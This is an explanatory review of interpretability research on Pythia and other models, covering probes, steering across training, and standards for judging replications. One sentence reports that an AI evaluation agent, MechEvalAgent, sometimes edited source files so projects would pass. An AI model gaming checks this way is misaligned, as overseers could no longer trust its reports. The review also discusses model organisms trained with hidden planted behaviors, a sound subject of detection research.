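Early in training, outputs are a poor guide to what a model has learned. They pass through the readout matrix, which the model is still learning. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues separate the two. A token's score is the dot product of the final hidden state h (the residual stream after the last layer and its normalization) and the token's row w in the readout. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

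Δ(h·w) = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the readout, and the third from both changing together.

Suppose the hidden state h has two entries, and u is the readout's row for "are" minus its row for "is", so the model picks "are" when h·u is positive. At an early checkpoint, h is (1, 2) and u is (1, −1), so h·u is −1 and the model wrongly picks "is". At a later checkpoint, h is (2, 2) and u is (2, 0), so h·u is 4. The change in the hidden state accounts for 1 of the rise of 5, the change in the readout for 3, and the joint term for 1. Combining the early hidden state with the later readout gives 2, so the model would pick "are". The early hidden state therefore already had the information, but the output didn't show it.

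A readout swap decodes one checkpoint's hidden state with another checkpoint's readout. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B's readout at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher score than "are". The final checkpoint's readout, applied to the same hidden state, gives "are" the higher score. Across 320 similar prompts, using the final readout on the step-1,000 states raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%.

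However, that gain depends on the coordinates. Hidden states and the readout can rotate together during training without changing any score, so He and colleagues also rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible. With this rotated readout, accuracy fell to 56.6%. The example shows that the choice of readout affects the answer, but not that the final readout is generally better at decoding early states.

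Swaps had a more robust effect on next-token loss. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss by 1.50 nats for Pythia-1B's step-256 hidden states and by 0.15 nats for its step-512 states. After rotation, a later readout was still the best choice for both sets of states. But English made up only 2.3% of the test tokens, compared with about 97% of Pythia's training data. For English, the best swap at step 256 lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats, and the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73. The large reductions therefore come mainly from languages that are rare in Pythia's training data.

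### Subject number in Pythia-6.9B

A probe does not use the readout. At step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's hidden states could tell singular from plural subjects with 93% accuracy, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was at chance. The model's accuracy had risen by step 1,000, the next published checkpoint, and both were at 100% by step 2,000. Subject number was therefore readable by step 512, and the model began to express it between steps 512 and 1,000.

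An immature readout can't fully explain this gap. The hidden states also had to change, because none of the other intermediate readouts, including the one from step 1,000, could pick the right verb from the step-512 hidden states.

The size of the gap varies between tasks, and not every gap reflects learning:

| Task in Pythia-6.9B | Probe at step 0 | Probe at the end | Model's own choice at the end |
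|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Verb after "The author that admires the senators" | 73% | 100% | 75% |
| Indirect object identification | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Larger of two numbers | 86% | 100% | 63% |

A probe on the untrained network already reached 92% accuracy on indirect object identification, so an early gap between probe and output on that task is weak evidence that the model had learned anything. The number task has the same problem, because a probe can learn a value for each number from its token even if the model doesn't compare the two numbers.

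Whether a model appears to express a concept also depends on how its answers are scored. In the sentence about the author, the model gave the correct verb a higher score than the wrong one 75% of the time, but the correct verb was never its top choice from the whole vocabulary. For some concepts, there is no clear lag between encoding and expression. When the choice was between "herself" and "himself", the probe and the model's own answers improved together.

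### When the readout reorganizes

In parameter-trajectory crosscoding, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the readout's weights instead of to activations, to find when the readout itself changes. The input is each token's row of weights at 32 checkpoints, so the method needs no text. Each feature belongs to a group of tokens, and moving a hidden state along the feature's direction changes the scores of all those tokens together.

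They measured six kinds of change between neighboring checkpoints, such as how far features rotated and how much their decoder norms changed, and looked for the period when all six were high at once. In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, this was between step 512 and about step 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. As a control, they ran 200 trials in which they shifted each measure in time at random. The real overlap was stronger than in any of these trials for the two smaller models (p = 0.005) and than in most of them for the largest (p = 0.04). Of the 21 crosscoders they fitted to Pythia, 20 gave the same period.

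The readout also began to group words by meaning around this time. In Pythia-160M, probes on the readout's rows were used to identify the tokens in each of 35 categories, such as animal nouns. Median accuracy started at chance and ended at 87%, and all 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000.

The evidence from OLMo-2-7B is weaker. Its readout seemed to change most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1% to 3% of the way through its first training stage. Random shifts produced this much overlap too often to rule out coincidence (p = 0.12). Even if the period is real, it resembles Pythia's only as a share of training, because it comes after about 35 times as many tokens.

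Pythia's previous-token heads and most of the features in Ge and colleagues' crosscoder also emerge around step 1,000. Those dates come from attention patterns and activations, so changes in the readout can't have distorted them. Dates based on outputs are less secure, as are dates based on scores computed through the readout, such as Tigges and colleagues' dates for name-mover heads.

### Changing only the readout's learning rate

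He and colleagues also tested whether the readout's own learning rate affects these dates. They trained four 31-million-parameter models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, all from the same starting weights. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate. For these three, they compared how well a probe and the model's own prediction identified how common the next token was.

| Readout learning rate | Median step at which features peak | Gap between probe and output closes by | Loss at step 128, relative to normal | Final loss |
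|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 128 | Step 2,048 | +0.88 | 3.41 |
| Normal | 64 | Step 1,024 | – | 3.38 |
| Four times normal | 32 | Step 1,024 | −1.20 | 3.37 |

A faster readout developed earlier and greatly lowered the early loss, but the final losses were almost equal. The fourth model had the normal rate but half the usual warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises from zero. Its features peaked at the same step as in the normal run.

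Each model was trained only once, so we don't know how much the peak steps would vary between training runs. The researchers fitted three crosscoders to each run and found that the peak steps don't depend on the crosscoder's seed. The early differences in loss are large and follow the order of the learning rates, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The effect may be smaller in larger models, where the readout holds a smaller share of the parameters (about 10% in Pythia-1B, compared with about 42% here).

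Two models from different families could encode a concept after the same number of tokens but express it at different times because their developers chose different learning rates.

### The *Lagged Coupling* experiment

Xun measured readability, expression and steerability together in *Lagged Coupling*. The study covers six Pythia sizes from 160M to 12B, eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and four families of short-answer task, giving 192 combinations. One family tests the basic contrast between answers, and the others add distracting cues, a conflicting prior expectation, or related but wrong material. Xun preregistered the study, fixing the measures, thresholds and decision rules before producing the data.

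The three measures were:

- **Readability:** the AUROC of a logistic regression probe at one layer.
- **Expression:** the AUROC of the model's answer score s, which is the score of the designated answer token minus the highest score of any other token.
- **Steerability:** the average change e in s after adding the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activations at that layer.

To judge whether a steering effect was larger than chance, Xun compared it with the effects of random directions of the same length:

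z = (e − mean of random effects) / standard deviation of random effects

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on the development data everywhere from step 1,000 onward. Expression developed much more slowly. In Pythia-12B, it rose from 0.52 at step 1,000 to 0.91 at the end. Steering mostly had no effect distinguishable from chance. The table shows z for each model and checkpoint, with all four task families combined. Only five of the 48 values, shown in bold, are at least 2 in magnitude.

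| Step | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.59 | −0.83 | −1.81 | **−2.68** | −1.88 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | −0.13 | **−2.65** | −0.57 | **−2.48** | −0.55 | **−2.43** |
| 4,000 | 0.17 | −0.07 | −0.67 | 0.00 | −0.36 | 0.63 |
| 8,000 | −0.95 | 0.25 | 1.21 | −0.91 | 0.80 | **2.49** |
| 16,000 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 1.38 | 0.75 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
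| 64,000 | −0.16 | −0.79 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.51 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | −0.60 | 1.22 | 0.97 | −0.56 | 0.45 | −0.56 |

Xun concludes that models become readable long before they become steerable, and that the lag doesn't shrink with size.

This was not one of the preregistered hypotheses, both of which came out undecided. The first was that the onset shifts with model size, and the estimated slope was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to 0.87. The second was that a combined measure of progress moves in a consistent direction during training. Three model sizes showed a negative trend and three showed no clear trend, so there was no majority. The 2.8B model met the rule for a negative trend by only about 6 trillionths.

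Xun then repeated the procedure on two sizes of OLMo-2. The results were in the same direction but less pronounced. The preregistered rules capped the verdict at "weak" for any replication with fewer than three sizes, so this one could not have scored higher.

Xun also writes that nobody had previously measured steerability across training, but She and colleagues had done so in Crystal a year earlier.

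### What the 48 values can support

If steering had no effect anywhere, about two of the 48 values would pass the threshold by chance. Five or more would pass in about 7% of such studies, assuming the values are independent. About one of those two would be positive, so chance is enough to explain the single positive value, for Pythia-12B at step 8,000. Xun also accepts that it may be noise.

The early negative values are harder to attribute to chance. All 12 values at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are below zero, which would happen about once in 4,000 tries if each sign were a coin toss. The values are probably not fully independent, since the models share training data and perhaps prompts. But She and colleagues found a similar effect in Crystal, where steering toward correct answers lowered accuracy at early checkpoints.

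The claim that readability comes first has limited support because the checkpoint grid starts at step 1,000, when the probes were already near their maximum. The grid therefore could not have shown either of the other measures coming earlier. It also lacks an untrained checkpoint, which would show how much the probes could decode from the prompts alone. *Learning to Read Out* reports 92% accuracy on indirect object identification at step 0, so these tasks may also have been readable before training. This would be easy to check with Pythia's step-0 checkpoints.

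Xun also claims that expression develops later in larger models, but the published values don't support this. Expression first exceeded 0.7 at step 143,000 in the 1B model, 32,000 in the 2.8B, 16,000 in the 6.9B and 32,000 in the 12B.

For the two largest models, the experiment may have been too noisy to detect an effect. Xun sets the noise floor at the typical size of a random direction's effect and counts anything below it as unresolved. The floor was 0.0286 for the 6.9B model and 0.0328 for the 12B model, while the largest steering effect in the study was 0.016. This also casts doubt on the two bold values for Pythia-12B, unless the noise was much lower at those checkpoints than for the model as a whole.

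Xun's explanation for the lag is that the model encodes the concept more and more strongly in its activations while the readout uses it less and less. The evidence is the ratio of the steering effect to the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction. In Pythia-12B, that size grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, and the steering effect at the end was only 0.11% of it. But the vector added for steering always had length 1, so the ratio would fall as the activations grew even if the vector's effect stayed constant. The final ratio also corresponds to an effect of about 0.002, one fourteenth of the noise floor.

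### Why persona directions steer so early

The persona directions from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* could steer OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of its pretraining. The three studies of steering through training differ in almost every important choice:

| | Evil in OLMo-3-7B | Short answers in Pythia | Anger in Crystal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Difference of means | Logistic regression probe | First principal component |
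| Strength | Half of the typical activation length | Length 1 | A factor of 40, at ten layers |
| Outcome | Rating of generated text | Score of one answer token | Rating of generated text |
| First clear effect in the intended direction | 0.2% of pretraining | None that lasts | 68% of training |

The way the direction is built could explain part of the gap. A probe finds the direction that best separates two groups, which may not be the direction in which their averages differ most. Suppose the averages differ by (4, 1), and the activations within each group have variances of 16 and 0.25 along the two axes. For normally distributed groups, the best probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.25, 4), a direction almost entirely along the less noisy second axis. If later layers read the concept from the first axis, a steering vector of length 1 moves the activation by 0.97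 along that axis when it follows the difference of means, but by only 0.06 when it follows the probe, so the probe's direction is about 16 times less effective for steering even though it is better for reading the concept.

To steer a model, a direction also has to affect something that the rest of the network uses. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scored how closely 24 pairs of opposed concepts aligned with the readout. Across five models, this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strength of steering. Some concepts were present but not aligned with the readout, and steering had no effect on them. *Learning to Read Out* describes a similar gap between probe and output, where the hidden state contains information that the readout doesn't use.

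Readability can still help to predict steerability. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that, across several model families, steering worked better when the positive and negative examples were further apart in activation space. Xun's results don't contradict this, because almost all of Xun's probes had an AUROC close to 1, which left hardly any variation in readability to predict which directions would steer. AUROC is also 1 for any two perfectly separated groups, however far apart they are.

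Strength may matter even more, because Xun's vectors kept a length of 1 however large the activations grew. If the final activations of Pythia-12B are about as large along each of its 5,120 dimensions as along the probe's direction, their total length is around 155, and Xun's vector is about 0.6% of that. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that the persona vectors were many times stronger. Xun reports that stronger vectors also had no effect, but expresses their strengths as multiples of a fixed length, so they are hard to compare with those in the persona study.

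The studies also measure different outcomes. In the persona study, steering stays on while the model writes, so each altered word can influence the next, and a judge rates the whole text. Xun measured the score of a single token. Steering toward cruelty may also be easier than steering toward the right answer, because many different outputs count as cruel, while the right answer requires favoring one particular token.

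Two experiments would help separate these explanations. The first would steer Pythia's answers with a difference-of-means direction at half the typical activation length. The second would steer OLMo-3 toward evil with the direction from a logistic regression probe, with length 1. Changing the direction and the strength one at a time would show how much each contributes.

Whether expression or steerability comes first also varies between concepts and models. Apertus-8B rarely produced humorous text when prompted until the last checkpoints, but steering it toward humor worked much earlier. This is nearly the reverse of the order seen for anger in Crystal.

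### Valence before and after preference training

A direction can exist long before it influences a particular behavior. Berg and Kaiser extracted a valence direction from OLMo-2-32B after pretraining and after each of three later stages: instruction training, direct preference optimization (DPO) and a final round of reinforcement learning. The four directions were almost identical, with pairwise cosines of at least 0.995. But in the zone experiment, steering barely affected the base model's choices, and the effect did not approach its final size until after DPO.

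Berg and Kaiser conclude that DPO taught the model to act on a valence representation it already had. The high cosines fit this account, but the directions were computed from the same passages at every stage, so the same differences in wording contribute to all four.

Alternatively, the base model may not have learned to answer a request to choose a zone. Berg and Kaiser also tested whether the text alone affected the choice. While steered, the finished assistant had written pleasant or unpleasant descriptions of the zones, and each version of the model then read them without steering. These descriptions hardly affected the base model's choices either, even though their mood was plain. A control question with an answer in the text, such as which zone had trees, would show whether the base model could choose a zone at all.

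In OLMo-3-7B, steering toward evil and sycophancy became weaker during DPO, so DPO doesn't make every direction more effective. Anyone claiming that a concept is steerable therefore needs to name both the behavior and the stage of training.

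## Judging and reporting a replication

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) says that interpretability research has no widely enforced standard for checking experiments. Researchers therefore have no shared rule for when a finding has replicated. Several groups have proposed steps toward one, and BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, had a special track on reproducibility in 2026.

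### Proposals for a shared standard

Lan and colleagues begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Peer review did not catch the contradiction. A third study later found that both accounts were partly right, but that the studies' methods differed too much to compare their results directly.

Lan and colleagues call for continuous review on a public platform. Researchers could post replications, negative results and partial results there at any time after a paper appears, and debate guidelines based on what they learn. Software would track which claims rest on which evidence and warn everyone following a claim if an assumption it depends on turned out to be false. Biologists did something comparable in 2001, when they agreed on the minimum information to report about microarray experiments.

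The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues say nobody should rely on its guidelines until researchers have tested them in practice. Their paper proposes a way to develop a standard, so it offers little that researchers could apply today.

*How to Audit a Claim*, on the website Mechanistic Validity, lists five checks to run in order, and a claim that fails one cannot pass a later one. The first check is whether the claim states its level of description, such as what a component does or what it represents. The site's *Case Studies* grades well-known findings by the strength of their evidence. Induction heads, for example, count as "triangulated" because several independent kinds of evidence agree. These grades cover all the evidence for a claim, whereas a replication verdict covers only the result of testing it again.

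### Matching claims to causal evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many interpretability findings fail to generalize because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They sort claims and evidence into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

| Level | Question about sycophancy | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict sycophantic replies? | A probe |
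| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often replies are sycophantic? | Steering, or removing a component |
| Counterfactual | Would this particular reply have been honest if the activations had been different? | An intervention plus a causal model that specifies what stays fixed |

Evidence from one level cannot establish a claim at a higher one, and even evidence at the right level may fit several explanations. If removing a group of attention heads ruins a model's performance on a task, the group matters, but another group might also be able to do the task. Results from a second model can therefore easily contradict a claim to have found "the circuit," but might not contradict a claim to have found "a circuit that can do this."

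Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often wording goes beyond evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper and assigned one level to the method and one to the wording. Of the 185 claims it could score, 99 (53.5%) had wording at a higher level than the method. In 23 of these the gap was two levels, typically because a paper used a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something. Overstatement was as common in the body of the papers as in their abstracts.

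The 53.5% depends heavily on how a few common words are read. The audit treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors lists "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. When they stopped counting 12 claims that rested only on conventional phrases, the share fell to 47.0%. Seven language models also repeated the classification. Their agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), below the preset target of 0.6. Claude Opus 4.5 itself rated only 41.9% of claims as overstated when it worked from a fixed prompt.

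Joshi and colleagues also recorded whether each claim in their audit had replicated, partly replicated, failed to replicate or had no known replication. They report no totals for these categories, so readers cannot tell whether overstated claims replicate less often than careful ones, which would be the most direct test of their argument. They mention one overstated paper whose findings several groups had replicated, and they warn against treating the gap as a measure of whether findings are reliable.

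### Replication by AI agents

Reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that runs the code for them. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether the code runs and reproduces the reported numbers, and whether the finding holds for a new model or new data.

The test covered 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people. The evaluating agent assessed each project three times, and a checklist item counted as failed if it failed in any run.

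| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects with at least one reproducibility failure | Over 90% |
| Projects with at least one failure of coherence | 80% |
| Agreement with human judges | Over 80% |
| Agreement when the agent could not run the code | About 45% |
| Problems found by the judges that the agent also found | 67 of 87 |
| Further problems found only by the agent | 51 |
| Average time per project for a human judge | 2.2 hours |

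The agent usually took less than half an hour on the AI-generated projects and about an hour on the others. In one project, it got a correlation of 0.72, while the report gave 0.66. The original code used only the first 20 examples, and the report did not mention this limit.

The 90% figure covers more than wrong results. The reproducibility checklist also includes missing packages and needlessly repeated code, and one failure in three runs was enough. The agreement figure is less independent than it looks, because the three human judges were authors of the paper and only one judged each project. In early tests, the agent sometimes edited the source files so that a project would pass. Anyone using such an agent should check afterwards that the original files are unchanged.

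Re-running code can confirm that it produced the reported numbers, but it also repeats any mistake in the design. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) instead gave AI agents one claim from each of 16 papers, without the paper or its code, and had them design their own tests. Human experts scored the best system at 83% to 92% on data use, design, execution and analysis.

Those scores measure the quality of the work, so a careful experiment that contradicted the paper could also score well. A new design tests whether a claim depends on the original method, but if the result differs, the claim may be wrong or the new design may be flawed. Running the original code first helps to distinguish between the two.

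### Planning a rhyme

A replication can reproduce an effect without finding its supposed cause. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) retested a claim from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. In the Anthropic study, Claude was given a line ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Anthropic suppressed these features and added one for "green", at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

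Jacopin split the result into three claims:

- Steering works at only one position.
- That position is the line break, several words before the rhyme.
- Features for the planned word are active there.

The single effective position is not enough to show planning, because a model that computes its rhyme only at the last moment would also have one, just before the rhyme.

The tests used four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The features came from cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but read from one layer and predict what that layer and later ones add to the residual stream. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, steering worked at a single position, as in Claude. But that position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme word, or in one case the second-to-last token. Steering at the line break had no effect. The injected word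 became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, reaching a probability of 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B.

Random features also had their largest effects at the last token, though these effects were far smaller. A single-peaked curve therefore shows where steering most influences the next word, and is weak evidence that two models share a mechanism.

These prompts ended just before the rhyme, which left the models nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore cut the prompts at the line break and had the models write the whole line. With one of the Gemma transcoders, steering at the line break made the injected word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, but the number of lines ending in that word's rhyme group rose only from 21 to 38. Even this small rise was misleading, because some lines counted only because they repeated the injected word. Excluding lines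 where that word appeared before the final word, the count was 20 without steering and 4 with it.

For the last test, Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed up to the line break only in the last word of the third line. Without using a transcoder, Jacopin copied the activations at the line break from one poem to the other in every layer. The rhyme switched to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying (p = 0.12). The test was large enough to detect a switch in 1.4% of lines, but it covered only Gemma 2 2B.

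Jacopin concludes that the planning features were "not recovered" and does not claim to have refuted the original. Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger than Gemma 2 2B, and Jacopin cites a study by Hanna and Ameisen in which planning grew stronger with model size. Anthropic also found features differently, by tracing them back from a finished line. Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words, which could miss an abstract plan. The copying test does not have this weakness, so it is the best evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't plan its rhymes at the line break.

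### Missing settings

Anthropic's report gave no numerical steering strength and no baseline probability for the injected word. Jacopin had to try eight strengths, and the best one ranged from 1 to 25 across the seven combinations. The choice of feature mattered even more. In one Qwen model, injecting a different feature for the same rhyme raised the largest increase in the word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold.

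The probability rose about 33,000-fold, but only from 0.00000027 to 0.009. Without the baseline probability, readers can't tell whether a large ratio would visibly change the text. Missing settings also make a replication's success or failure harder to interpret, because a researcher who tries one strength may miss a real effect, and one who tries dozens may find a match by luck. The original study should publish its settings, and the replication should report every setting it tried.

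Software is another hidden setting that can change results. Jacopin's earlier code read activations from the wrong point in each layer, which made rhyme features appear active at the last token. At the correct point, their activation was exactly zero. Changing software versions also moved one headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687, although the weights were identical.

### The model organism lottery

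Researchers often test interpretability tools on model organisms, which are models trained to have a hidden behavior, and check whether the tools can find that behavior. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Model Organism Lottery* whether the results depend on how the model acquired the behavior.

The study used 61 models made from two base models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three behaviors: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. The seven training methods included imitating example chats, reading documents that described the behavior, and direct preference optimization (DPO). Some methods also mixed in unrelated data. The most realistic method added the behavior to the data for OLMo's original DPO stage.

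A behavior is easier to detect in a model that shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training so that models with the same behavior showed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points of the realistic version. They applied four tools, including activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and steering.

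The training method made a large difference to how easy the models were to interpret, but the ranking of methods from easiest to hardest was mostly inconsistent between behaviors. The two base models had similar rankings for Italian food and quite different ones for cake baking, so the paper's conclusion that rankings "rarely transfer" between base models is a little stronger than its results support. But with activation oracles and steering, the realistic method produced the hardest or second-hardest models to interpret for essentially every behavior and both base models.

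Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data reliably made behaviors harder to detect. Szablewski and colleagues later ran eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, and detection fell in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four.

Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so results from several runs of one training method could agree closely and still not hold for other methods. But Szablewski and colleagues tested data order only for cake baking, which the tools rarely detected. All the models were small and had deliberately planted behaviors, so the size of these differences may not carry over to behaviors that large models learn by themselves.

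Someone replicating a ranking should report it separately for each behavior and base model. An average could hide a complete reversal.

### Five verdicts

The following scale is a suggestion based on these problems, and no journal or workshop has adopted it.

| Verdict | When to use it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated | Every part of the claim holds. | Results that pass thresholds fixed in advance and beat matched controls, including a test of the mechanism if the claim names one |
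| Effect only | The effect recurs, but the claimed mechanism does not appear. | The same evidence for the effect, plus a test that could have detected the mechanism |
| Partial | The claim holds in only some of the models or conditions it covers. | Separate results for each, including those that failed |
| Failed | The effect is absent. | A test that works in the original model and is precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that would count |
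| Untestable | The test cannot decide. | A named obstacle, such as missing settings, wrong weights or a model that cannot do the task |

A replication report should give a verdict for each model before giving one for the claim overall. In the poetry study, the verdict for Gemma 2 2B is "effect only", because steering worked at a single position but neither steering nor copying activations at the line break changed the rhyme. Most of the Qwen results are closer to "untestable", because steering barely had an effect and the Qwen models used different transcoders from Gemma and Llama, which could explain the weak result.

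The breadth of a claim determines what a failed replication rules out. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* retests an Anthropic finding about introspection in Claude. The original data fit three claims: that introspection is general among large models after post-training, that it comes from Anthropic's training, or that only the strongest Claude models have it. A failure in Llama counts against the first claim but not the other two.

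### A completed report

Suppose a study finds a mood direction at layer 12 of 24 in the main Pythia-410M model. Adding the direction makes the model's continuations more cheerful. Removing it after a cheerful prompt makes them less cheerful, which suggests that the model itself uses the direction. An invented replication might report:

| Item | What to report | Entry in the invented study |
|---|---|---|
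| Revision and hash | Commit, file format and hash of every weight file; software versions | Listed for all 13 models; safetensors files; no two hashes the same |
| Seeds | Which runs, and any exclusions decided in advance | Pythia-410M seeds 1 to 9; seeds 3 and 4 kept despite their loss spikes |
| Families | Developer, size and training stage | Pythia-410M and 14M, OLMo 2 1B, Gemma 2 2B; all base models |
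| Depth rule | How layers correspond | Halfway: layer 12 of 24, 3 of 6, 8 of 16 and 13 of 26; other layers in an appendix |
| Strength and baseline | Every strength tried, and the result without steering | 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 of the typical activation length; 0.3 chosen on separate prompts; 30% cheerful without steering |
| Controls | Matched directions, and a test on the original model | 100 random directions of equal length; the same code gives +18 points in the original model |
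| Thresholds fixed in advance | What counts as success | A change of at least 10 points that exceeds 95 of the 100 controls; eight of nine seeds; at least 80% of continuations coherent |
| Failures | Everything that fell short, including dropped models | Seed 3, OLMo when removing the direction, both Gemma tests, and Pythia-14M (35% coherent) |

A study that matches SAE features would also need the same-model baseline, from SAEs trained with different seeds.

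With 1,000 continuations per condition, the changes in the share of cheerful continuations, in percentage points, are:

| Model | Direction added | Direction removed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, nine seeds | +12 to +21 in eight, +4 in seed 3 | −11 to −18 in eight, −3 in seed 3 | Replicated |
| OLMo 2 1B | +14 | −1 | Effect only |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3 | −2 | Failed |
| Pythia-14M | – | – | Untestable |

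The overall verdict is "partial", because the claim holds across seeds of Pythia-410M but not in the other two families.

The verdict on Gemma depends on the number of continuations. The 95% interval for its 3-point rise runs from about −1 to 7, which excludes the 10 points needed for success. With only 100 continuations per condition, the interval would run from about −10 to 16, and the same rise would be "untestable" because the study could not rule out an effect of 10 points or more.

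### The cost to exploratory work

Strict rules could slow a young field. Researchers often don't know which measure matters until they look at the data, and extra seeds and controls take time and computing power. Lan and colleagues agree that the field's early freedom was useful. They want guidelines to cover only the minimum an experiment needs, and think the community should drop any guideline that seems arbitrary.

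Fixed thresholds can also be poorly chosen. Before running the random controls, Jacopin required that no random direction raise the injected word's probability more than tenfold. For common words such as "that", many random directions exceeded this limit because the starting probability was tiny. Jacopin reported this and switched to absolute probabilities. Thresholds can also leave hypotheses unresolved, as they did for both main hypotheses in Xun's preregistered Pythia study.

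Neither case is a good reason to drop thresholds, because researchers can still explore as long as readers can tell which analyses they added later. Jacopin had not planned to recount the rhymes, but the recount showed that the apparent success came from repeated words, and the paper labels it exploratory.

Stricter demands can also lead to discoveries. An earlier version of the poetry study sampled only 20 lines per condition, too few to distinguish a near-zero baseline from any rate below 40%. A reviewer asked how small an effect the test could detect, so Jacopin reran it with far more lines, again using one consumer graphics card. The larger run revealed that steering at the line break was putting the injected word at the start of the line.

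It is therefore reasonable to require the full table from anyone who claims that a finding has replicated or failed to replicate. An exploratory paper on one model could report just the revision, the settings and the number of things tried, and limit its claim to that model. These details take minutes to record during the work and may be impossible to recover a year later.
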